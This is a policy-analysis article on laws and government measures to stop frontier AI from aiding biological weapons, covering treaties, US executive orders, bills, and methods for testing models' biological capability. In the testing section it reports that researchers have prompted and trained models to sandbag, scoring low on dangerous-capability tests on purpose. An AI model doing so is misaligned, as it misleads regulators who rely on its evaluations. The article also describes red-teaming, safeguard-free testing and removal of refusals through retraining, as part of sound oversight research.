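# Enforceable biosecurity measures for frontier AI in national policy

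## How AI models bear on biological weapons, and which laws already applied

Biosecurity measures for frontier AI are the laws, regulations and government policies that aim to stop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Laws often identify these models by a training-compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, written as FLOP, above which a rule applies. Some governments have asked an agency to study the risk, while others have given a named body the power to demand information and fine companies.

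*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) defines biosecurity as preventing people from making, acquiring or releasing harmful agents deliberately or without authority, and biosafety as preventing accidents in legitimate research. Biosecurity failed in 2001, when someone sent anthrax through the US mail, killing five people and infecting seventeen. Biosafety failed in 2014, when safety lapses at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) exposed dozens of its employees to live anthrax. Concern about AI models is mostly about biosecurity, though a model that speeds up laboratory work can also speed up mistakes.

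### Two kinds of model

General-purpose frontier models, such as those behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text and other material. In biology, they can summarise the technical literature, explain a procedure and suggest why an experiment failed. Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and usually produce a prediction or a design for a molecule. Evo 2, for example, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA and can generate new sequences. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and of the molecules they bind to.

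General-purpose and biological AI models help different people. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) expect general-purpose models to matter most to people with limited training, because the models reduce the need for specialist knowledge. Biological AI models mainly extend what people with a working laboratory can already do. A state weapons programme has its own experts, so it gains little from a better explanation of a textbook method, but it might gain from a better design tool.

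Researchers have used the AI design tools Evo and Evo 2 to generate whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory, but this is still far from designing a human pathogen. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and experiments had confirmed the result.

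There is also no clear line between general-purpose and biological AI models. Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, has designed new proteins that bound to their chosen targets in laboratory tests. Developers also build agents, in which a general-purpose model plans a task and runs other software, including biological AI models, and sometimes laboratory robots. A rule that sorts models by how they were built may therefore miss what people can do by combining them.

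These capabilities all have ordinary medical uses. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein models to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. Policies therefore usually aim to block only a narrow range of assistance, which is harder to write into law than a complete ban.

### Uplift, safeguards and open weights

The standard measure of the danger is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than with the tools they would otherwise use, such as a search engine or a textbook. A model that recites alarming facts may provide no uplift if the same facts are easy to find online. Uplift also depends on the user, so a single figure for a model means little. So far, researchers have measured clearer gains in computer-based tasks than in hands-on laboratory work.

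Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that developers use to try to keep a model from helping with dangerous work. Refusals suit chatbots, since a plain-language request often gives some sign of its purpose, but they work poorly for biological AI models. Chan and colleagues explain that a model that takes in one DNA sequence and outputs another has no representation of the user's intent, so it has no basis for refusing. Developers of these models have to rely on outside controls, such as limits on what goes into the training data and who may use the model.

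Nearly all safeguards also depend on the developer running the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights), run them privately and alter them. The developer can then no longer monitor use, block a customer or withdraw the model, and users can remove its refusals through further training. Publishing the weights is therefore close to irreversible. A regulator can still require testing before publication, but the developer could not fulfil a duty to monitor misuse afterwards.

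Scientists still have good reasons to want open models, because they need to check and build on one another's work. When Google DeepMind first restricted access to AlphaFold 3, leading scientists objected in an open letter, and within six months the company had released the source code and made the weights available. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that academic norms strongly favour openness. A law restricting such releases would meet the same resistance from people with no interest in weapons.

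### Where a government can place a rule

Turning an intention to do harm into a biological weapon involves several stages: knowledge, design, material, laboratory work and release. A government can regulate each stage, and the duty falls on a different party at each one. The division of duties below draws on a matrix by Chan and colleagues.

| Stage | Where a rule can sit | Who would carry the duty |
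|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Tests of a general-purpose model before release; refusals and monitoring in use | Model developers; cloud companies that host models |
| Design | Training data, weights and access to biological AI models | Developers of those models; holders of biological data |
| Material | Orders for synthetic DNA; possession of dangerous agents | DNA suppliers; makers of DNA-writing machines; laboratories |
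| Laboratory work | Registration, inspection, human approval of automated experiments | Laboratories; research funders |
| Release | Criminal law; disease monitoring and response | Police; public-health agencies |

A rule on the model acts early and covers every user of a hosted service at once. Its weakness is that it requires separating dangerous requests from the many legitimate ones that look like them. Rules on training data act even earlier. For instance, the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans, although later work showed that further training can restore some of what such an omission removes.

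A rule on the supplier or the laboratory covers something physical, which an inspector can count. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because a sequence, whether designed by a person or an AI model, has no physical effect until somebody makes the molecule. But the screening of DNA orders has gaps, and a government that relied on screening alone would have no other safeguard when it failed.

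Laboratory work has historically been the hardest stage to shorten, because people learn much of the skill through practice rather than from text. Companies that run experiments for remote clients, some with robots, reduce the need for that skill. In the United States, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, these companies have to meet the government's biosafety-level requirements only if they receive federal funding.

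The public bodies that examine AI models are new. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests frontier models and researches their risks.

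### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 states parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*. They undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons (Article I) and not to help anyone else get them (Article III).

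These duties fall on states, so the Convention applies to an AI company only through whatever national law its government has passed to implement it. Article IV, which UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* reproduces, requires each state to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development or possession of the banned agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery. A government could cite the word "prevent" to justify a rule on AI models, but the article does not require that particular measure, and states differ widely in what they have done.

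The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectorate. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member demand an inspection of another, and the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks nuclear material. A state that suspects a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention can consult the other members under Article V or ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the treaty's three depositaries, each have a veto in the Council.

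Soviet history shows how much a determined state could hide. In 1979, four years after the treaty took effect, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Meanwhile, the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which came to light only in the 1990s, turned smallpox into a weapon on an industrial scale. The treaty's administration remains very small. *อนุสัญญาห้ามอาวุธชีวภาพ Biological Weapons Convention*, an introductory guide with figures from September 2024, lists an annual budget of just over $2.1 million and a support unit in Geneva.

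Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have spent four years negotiating improvements to it, including verification, in a working group due to report to a review conference in 2027. At its August 2026 session, the group adopted only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group then had five negotiating days left to finish its work, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), which found progress on a mechanism for reviewing science and technology but deep disagreement over controls on transfers. On 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the Convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread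 of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

Verification would be difficult even with agreement. Chan and colleagues point out that biological samples and digital files are far harder to account for than the material in a nuclear bomb. An inspectorate built for weapons programmes would also not necessarily have the authority to inspect an AI company.

### The US Federal Select Agent Program

In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program comes closest to what people usually mean by enforcement. Outside that program, no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries penalties, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a Congressional Research Service briefing updated in November 2026. The rest of the system is a mix of narrower laws, federal guidance and self-governance.

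The Federal Select Agent Program grew out of a 1995 case in which police arrested a microbiologist who had misrepresented the reason for buying three vials of plague bacteria. The following year Congress ordered a list of dangerous agents and a register of laboratories that transferred them. It extended the rules to possession and use after the 2001 anthrax attacks. The list now has 63 agents and toxins, including anthrax, smallpox and ricin, according to the programme's *About Us* page. The CDC runs the programme jointly with an agency of the Department of Agriculture.

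A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent must register, and everyone who will work with the agent must pass an FBI security check. Inspectors visit, sometimes unannounced, and the laboratory must report any theft, loss or release. If regulators find a problem, they can order corrections, suspend or revoke the registration, or refer the case for penalties. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* puts the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation. Knowingly possessing a listed agent without registration can bring up to five years in prison, or up to ten for people whom the law bars from access.

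In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered entities and carried out 196 inspections. It denied access to 18 people, referred 14 security matters to the FBI, and suspended or revoked no registrations. The regulator's own statistics are not enough to tell whether the lack of suspensions and revocations reflects good compliance or lenient enforcement, but they do show that oversight is routine. In 2025 the program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days. No federal body has a comparable record of overseeing AI models.

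The programme covers only the agents and toxins on its list. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not listed, so the programme does not regulate who holds or uses it, even though the pandemic killed at least seven million people. There may be sound practical reasons for leaving it off, since hospitals and laboratories everywhere had to handle it. Its close relative, the original SARS virus, is listed, but eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the online text of the regulation, gave laboratories until December 2012 to declare it, nine years after the 2003 outbreak. The law requires a review of the list at least every two years, but a review can add only what someone already knows to be dangerous, and a biological AI model can generate sequences that match nothing on any list.

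Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call the programme very stringent for agents on the list and say there is almost no federal oversight of the rest. They add that developing a new pathogen off the list is not a federal crime, but that claim is too broad. Section 175 of the federal criminal code, which became law in May 1990 to implement the Biological Weapons Convention, makes it a crime to develop or possess any biological agent for use as a weapon, listed or not. The section punishes people who knowingly pursue a weapon, but it gives no agency the job of checking a laboratory, or a model, beforehand.

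In July 2026 the White House barred federal support for defined kinds of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful. The policy covers laboratory work that starts from a computer-generated design. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models that could produce such designs, unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, takes part. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of November 2026, Congress had passed no law giving any agency broad regulatory authority over AI, either in biology or in general.

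## The difference between asking an agency to assess a risk and enforcing a rule

Governments worried about AI and biological weapons often start by instructing one of their own agencies to study the problem. Such an instruction, known as a tasking, binds only that agency. Enforcement authority is a legal power to demand information from a company, order it to change something or penalise it. American official texts use the verb "shall" for both, so telling them apart requires checking who has to act and what happens if they don't.

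### Six elements of an enforceable measure

An enforceable measure specifies who must comply, what triggers the duty, what test applies, who verifies the result, who pays, and what happens after a breach. Leaving out any one of these can make the others useless.

An AI developer cannot break a law that binds only a cabinet secretary. Developers who are bound by a law need to know when their duty begins. A training-compute threshold is a crude but clear trigger, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. If the duty applied to any "dangerous" model, each developer would have to judge its own model, and a regulator would struggle to prove that judgment wrong.

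The test defines what counts as compliance. Without one, a company that spent months with specialist testers and a company that spent an afternoon with a list of questions could both report that they had checked for biological risk. Someone other than the developer also has to verify the result. Otherwise, a breach can stay hidden for years, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

Verification costs money, and US law approves spending in two steps. An authorisation permits spending on a purpose, and a separate appropriation provides the funds. An agency with only an authorisation has no money to hire staff for the task. Many US texts therefore make a task "subject to the availability of appropriations", which excuses the agency if Congress does not provide the funds.

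When breaking a rule has no consequence, compliance depends on goodwill. Several leading developers voluntarily test their models for biological risks, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that some have rolled back safety and transparency measures. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 model without publishing a safety report. No federal law required one, so regulators had no breach to act on.

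### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. It directed about 50 federal bodies to take about 100 actions. The order dealt with AI and biological weapons mainly in section 4.2, which was aimed at companies, and section 4.4, which was aimed at government agencies (Federal Register, 2023).

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The order called the models it covered "dual-use foundation models", roughly meaning frontier models that could cause serious harm. The table compares Section 4.2 with each of the six elements.

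| Element | Wording in section 4.2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" these models | Private developers had a duty, once Commerce imposed it |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, until Commerce set its own conditions | A clear line, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data |
| Test | Results of safety testing based on NIST guidance; until then, "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" | Before the guidance existed, a company that ran no tests had no results to report |
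| Who verifies | Companies provide "information, reports, or records" | Commerce could read the reports, but the section created no inspectors and no government tests |
| Who pays | Nothing | The section provided no money for checking what companies sent |
| Breach | Nothing | Any penalty would have had to come from the Defense Production Act |

Red-team testing means deliberately trying to get harmful results out of a model. Until NIST had written its guidance, the order required companies to report any such tests of whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. This would have given the government information that companies could otherwise withhold. But section 4.2 only required disclosure, so a company could have reported that its model gave substantial help with a biological weapon and released the model the next day without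 breaching that section.

Section 4.4 dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It first required the Secretary of Homeland Security to evaluate, within 180 days, "the potential for AI to be misused" to develop or produce such weapons. The Secretary also had to consult experts, including some from private AI laboratories, "as appropriate", but could choose whom to ask. Section 4.4 did not oblige any laboratory to answer or to hand over a model.

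The Secretary then had to send the president a report assessing which types of model might pose a risk and making recommendations "for regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of those models, including requirements for safety evaluations. The drafters came close to a rule here, since they wanted advice on what a binding requirement should look like. But the president did not have to respond to the recommendations, and no agency had to turn them into a proposed regulation.

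Other biological tasks followed the same pattern. The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The study was to cover how AI could increase or reduce biosecurity risks, and the risks of training models on the government's pathogen data. The Secretary of Energy had to develop a plan for tools to test AI models for biological and other threats, but had to carry it out only "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations".

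Section 4.4 worked as a request for a risk assessment. The Department of Homeland Security delivered its report to the White House in April 2024, around the deadline, and published it in June, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) quotes the report as describing "known limitations" in how the United States regulates biological and chemical security and enforces its rules. The order had invited advice on regulation, but the department's recommendations built on voluntary pledges companies had already made, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*.

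The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump rescinded the order by another executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A further order that month (Federal Register, 2025) told senior officials to "immediately review" everything agencies had done under the rescinded order. Section 4.2 had imposed a duty on companies, but because that duty came from an executive order, the next president could withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

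### National Security Memorandum 25

In October 2024, a year after the order, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (hosted by the American Presidency Project), which turned parts of the order into instructions for national security agencies. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute at NIST, since renamed CAISI, the government's main contact for testing frontier models. The tests were to cover, among other things, whether a model could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons.

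The memorandum's central instruction required the institute to seek testing, but developers could refuse. "Subject to private sector cooperation", the institute "shall pursue voluntary preliminary testing of at least two frontier AI models" before their release. If every developer had refused, the institute would still have complied by asking. If a test had found a serious danger, the institute would have sent the developer its findings and "any associated recommendations", which the developer could have ignored.

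Memorandum 25 demanded more of agencies than of companies:

- Any agency that tested an AI model had to share the results with the institute within 30 days.
- The institute had to issue guidance on measuring a model's capacity to help with biological weapons, and to report to the president at least once a year.
- The institute and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security had 210 days to plan classified tests for biological and chemical threats.
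- The Department of Energy had 270 days to set up a pilot project with facilities for running such tests.

The plan for classified tests had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake them for work on offensive weapons. A government that tests how far a model can help with a biological weapon has to do some of the same thinking as a banned weapons programme. This is a good reason to do some testing inside government, under supervision, and it means the necessary facilities take time to build.

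The memorandum was also poorly timed. The first deadline for its biological tasks fell in April 2025, 180 days after signature, when a new president had been in office for three months. President Trump left the memorandum in place when he rescinded Order 14110, but in June 2026 he replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinds "associated guidance".

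The public text of NSPM-11 covers how the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. It contains no instruction to test models for biological risk, though it provides for a classified annex that might. It does require agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, unless the agencies grant a temporary waiver. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to disable a system that the armed forces depend on. A president can therefore put pressure on AI developers through government contracts without a new law, but in NSPM-11 the White House used that power to protect military supply. Like many such documents, the memorandum is "subject to the availability of appropriations" and creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

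### America's AI Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan acknowledges that the most powerful AI systems may pose new national security risks "in the near future", including in the development of biological weapons. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, lists the plan's proposals under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions".

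The plan recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". It also recommends building and updating the necessary tests and recruiting leading AI researchers into government. It sets no deadline for this work and no minimum number of models, and developers do not have to take part. Even Memorandum 25 had set a minimum of two models and a deadline of 180 days. The plan also suggests that, "over time", regulators "should explore" using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

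The plan recommends "enforcement mechanisms" for DNA suppliers in place of voluntary attestation. It also criticises Order 14110 as the beginning of "an onerous regulatory regime". Its voluntary approach to models was therefore probably deliberate. In August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues described the plan as nonbinding and said its priorities had not yet been translated into new policies. The executive order on advanced models that President Trump signed in June 2026 is also voluntary, and its review covers only cybersecurity.

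### Bills that would order only studies or strategies

A new president can revoke an executive order but not an act of Congress. Yet several of the bills directly addressing AI and biological weapons would only give agencies more tasks. Senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) in July 2023. In February 2025, Senators Ted Budd and Edward Markey introduced the *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025), S. 501. The House of Representatives passed the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), H.R. 1736, in November 2025.

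| Bill | Who would have to act | What they would have to produce | Last recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act | An assistant secretary of health | Risk assessments, with no deadline | Lapsed and not reintroduced |
| S. 501 | The Secretary of Health and Human Services | A strategy for Congress within 180 days | Senate committee, as of June 2026 |
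| H.R. 1736 | The Secretary of Homeland Security | An assessment within a year, then annually for five years | Passed by the House; Senate committee, as of September 2026 |

None of the three contains a duty for AI developers, a test for models, a sum of money or a penalty. They differ in how useful the resulting study would be.

The 2023 bill was the loosest. Under AGORA's text of the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, the assistant secretary "shall conduct risk assessments" of whether AI could help develop new pathogens or biological weapons. Publishing a summary in the national health security strategy was among the activities that this work "may include", so the assistant secretary could have complied without sharing the assessment outside the department.

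S. 501 is more specific. The Secretary "shall prepare and submit" a strategy that identifies gaps in public-health capabilities and ways to fill them. The strategy must address the use of AI to develop biological weapons and to design viruses or bacteria that resist treatment. It must also include metrics, but these would measure how well the health department was meeting its own goals. The bill mostly concerns preparing for an attack and would do little to stop a model from helping with one. It had not moved beyond its first committee by June 2026, according to Legilist's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025).

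H.R. 1736 would produce the most useful assessments of the three. They would be annual, the unclassified part would go on a public website, and the Secretary would have to brief congressional committees within 30 days. The FBI and the intelligence agencies would have to share what they know, but AI developers would not, even though they are often the first to see someone trying to misuse a model. Each assessment would also have to analyse incidents from the previous calendar year in which terrorists used or tried to use generative AI to improve their ability to develop or deploy such weapons. A newly released model with a dangerous capability might not appear in an assessment until somebody had tried to exploit it.

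According to LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), the House passed H.R. 1736 by voice vote and sent it the next day to a Senate committee, where it remained in September 2026. Two senators introduced a companion bill, the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026), in June 2026. Both versions and S. 501 will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027. The Congressional Research Service lists another bill of this type, S. 4363, as an option for the next Congress. That bill would add the risks of engineering biology, and how to modernise the relevant legal powers, to the government's next biodefense threat assessment.

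### Should assessment come first?

One good reason to begin with assessment is that the science is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service points out that an AI-generated design may not work, and that the peaceful uses of the same biology can make the risks hard to evaluate. If Congress set a legal limit too early, it could obstruct vaccine research and still miss the capability that mattered. H.R. 1736 states that the challenges posed by terrorists' use of generative AI "are not well understood".

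Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argues in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that agencies should recruit experts who understand both AI and biology, since generalists would not be enough. She also warns against testing for every possible harm, because dozens of separate evaluations would be expensive to sustain and could draw attention to lesser risks. She recommends that CAISI start with the worst outcomes, especially pandemics, identify the capabilities that could lead to them, and then design tests for those capabilities. A statute that listed the required tests before anyone had done this work could commit the government to the wrong ones.

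Assessment is also more flexible. Frontier AI changes quickly, and an agency can usually revise its guidance much faster than Congress can amend a law. Order 14110, for example, let Commerce update its thresholds "as needed on a regular basis". Studies are also easier to pass, as the voice vote on H.R. 1736 suggests. Senator Markey defended the 2023 bill by saying that the federal government "has fallen behind before" on emerging technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Senators Want Assessment of AI Created Biosecurity Threats*. On this view, it is better to pass a modest bill early than to attempt an ambitious one and fail.

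Sherwood-Randall and colleagues object that the proposals in Congress on biological risks centre on "assessment and preparedness rather than enforceable constraints", because a study changes nothing unless someone has to act on it. They point to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a body required by statute, which gave Congress detailed recommendations across the whole field. As of August 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive legislation in response.

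The history of the Homeland Security report supports the objection. In April 2024, the department told the president how AI might contribute to biological and chemical threats. Nineteen months later, the House voted for H.R. 1736, which would have the same department assess a closely related threat every year. The bill would add something, since a yearly record of terrorist attempts is different from a single study of what models can do. But some scientific uncertainty will always remain, and if uncertainty is enough to justify another study, it can justify one every year. Congress wrote the select-agent rules only in response to incidents.

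Assessment has still achieved something. The idea that the government should test frontier models for biological risk survived a change of president, and Hopkins notes that the Action Plan's recommendation resembles the one in Memorandum 25. CAISI manages voluntary agreements with developers for this testing. If Congress ever makes testing compulsory, an agency with experienced staff and working tests could begin much sooner than a new one. Uncertainty is also a weaker argument against some elements than others. A government that does not yet know where to set a safety limit can still require companies to report their test results, as section 4.2 did, and those reports would help it decide.

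Drafters can also require the next step in the document that requests an assessment. Order 14110 did this for some other risks. The Department of Homeland Security first had to write AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Officials then had 240 days to coordinate work to "take steps for the Federal Government to mandate such guidelines", or the appropriate parts of them. Commerce had 90 days to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model with potential for cyberattacks, and the president gave the department emergency economic powers to carry them out. For AI models and biological weapons, section 4.4 required reports and recommendations but set no deadline for anyone to act on them.

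## Testing a model for dangerous biological capability

If a law requires developers to test for biological risk, the choice of test matters because different methods give different results for the same generation of models. Two studies published in February 2026 tested large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, from 2025. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that access to the models made beginners about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found that access to similar models made no significant difference to whether beginners could complete a core set of laboratory tasks.

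### What a test protocol has to specify

A test's protocol, or written plan, must settle seven things before a regulator can rely on the result. The table's example is the trial by Hong and colleagues, which Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025.

| What to specify | Why it matters | Active Site's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can explain a technique well and still give bad advice on a particular experiment | Completing laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence |
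| Threat scenario | Help that is useless to a professional may matter to a beginner | A beginner working alone in a fully equipped laboratory |
| Comparison group | Uplift is a difference between two groups | Similar beginners with the internet but no AI models |
| Model version | Developers change their models often | The newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including some released during the trial |
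| Safeguards on or off | The result can change completely | Safety filters off |
| Pass mark | Without one, nobody can fail | None |
| Action that follows | Without one, failing changes nothing | None |

As a research group, Active Site had no reason to set a pass mark or a consequence for failing. Legislators or a regulator have to decide how much added risk a country will accept, because that is a political choice. If they don't, a developer and a regulator can read the same excellent study and draw opposite conclusions.

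Deciding which version of a model to test is not simple. SecureBio, a non-profit that builds many of the leading biological tests, had access to several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for two of them, the likely launch version and the same version without its safeguards. The results with safeguards show what an ordinary customer would get, while those without show what users could get if they found a way around the refusals. A regulator needs both figures for a hosted model. For an open-weight model, the figure that matters is the one without safeguards, since users can remove the refusals themselves.

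### Question sets and troubleshooting tests

The cheapest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers that a computer can mark. Early benchmarks mostly tested textbook knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test instead measures how well a model can give practical help with experiments that have gone wrong, which is closer to what a person in a laboratory would want from it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

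That result made benchmarks less useful for regulators. While models scored below experts, their low scores were fairly good evidence that they could not give dangerous help. A high score doesn't prove that a model can give such help, because answering questions about an experiment is different from getting one to work. METR concludes that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess the risk.

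Researchers have prompted and trained models to sandbag, which means doing badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while doing well on other tests. A regulator who treats a low score as a pass therefore needs some assurance that the developer has not deliberately produced it.

Many benchmark tasks have also become too easy to separate stronger models from weaker ones, according to *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from RAND, an American research institute. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, bear more closely on real risks. A law could keep up with these changes by leaving the choice of benchmark to a technical agency, since one that named a particular benchmark could be out of date within a year or two.

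SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score, to track the overall trend. It uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI progress. The method models the expected score on a benchmark as a function of the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates both from all the results together. This lets researchers compare models that did not all take the same tests. In June 2026 SecureBio began publishing the index on a dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years of models. SecureBio runs each test with identical settings for every model, which matters because a change in instructions or available tools can change a score.

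The index has risen clearly from one generation of models to the next, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. But some newer models score below older ones from the same company because the developer has added safeguards that refuse risky biology questions. A lower score can therefore mean that a model is less capable or that it refuses more, and the two call for different responses. The index also only ranks models against one another, and no score marks the point where a beginner could make a weapon with a model's help. A regulator could sensibly treat a large jump as a reason to examine a model more closely, but the index would not be a sound basis for a pass mark.

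Newer benchmarks have models carry out tasks instead of answering questions. In SecureBio's Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, or ABC-Bench, models use software to design DNA sequences and write instructions for laboratory robots. Their results are compared with those of PhD biologists who have at least one year of experience in molecular biology and two in coding. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that frontier models consistently matched or beat these biologists on tasks built around well-documented procedures. These tests are closer to real work, but they cover only separate parts of it, mostly those done on a computer.

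As models improve, comparing them with experts stops being useful. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* lists how to measure a model that outperforms every human expert as one of the field's most pressing problems. Evaluators have to write the questions and know the right answers, which gets harder when the best available experts score below the model.

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, biologists probe the model and judge whether its answers would help an attacker. They can follow up on promising replies and may find dangers that benchmarks miss. But the result depends on who the testers are, how long they spend and how strictly they grade. A second team might reach a different verdict, which would make a regulator's decision harder to defend in court.

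Testers can measure how much a model helps by including a control group that works without it. In 2026, Anthropic asked 33 PhD-level biologists to write protocols for catastrophic biological scenarios, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. Those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for the others, though graders judged that even the best plans were not fully viable. In a similar Anthropic test of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, participants with PhDs scored nearly twice as high with the model as without it on a task about reconstructing a virus.

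These are among the few results on people who already have training, and they suggest that experts gain from models too. But the samples are small, the developer tested its own products, and the scores were for written plans. Publishing the plans and the marking scheme in full would be dangerous, so outsiders can't easily check the grading. Government testers with security clearance could check it, which is one of the better arguments for having them.

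### Trials of people with and without a model

A controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers give one group access to AI models, withhold them from a comparable group, and see how much better the first group does.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much AI models helped people with eight sets of computer-based biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI models and working with only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did longer problems, usually one each, which took up to 13 hours. Overall, participants were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

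Beginners with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate the beginners' advantage. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, which means the beginners were not getting the best answers the models could give. A tester who measures only how people perform with a model may therefore underestimate what a more skilful user could do.

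For a laboratory trial, Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer, or were short. Nobody gave the participants in Active Site's trial a protocol or told them which materials to use, and the assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

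| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for cell culture came close. When Hong and colleagues looked only at people who had attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture difference was significant, at 79.7% with models against 62.5% without. The group with models also got further on average within each task, and for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people in that group completed the step. In an analysis chosen after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced success, to 2.62.

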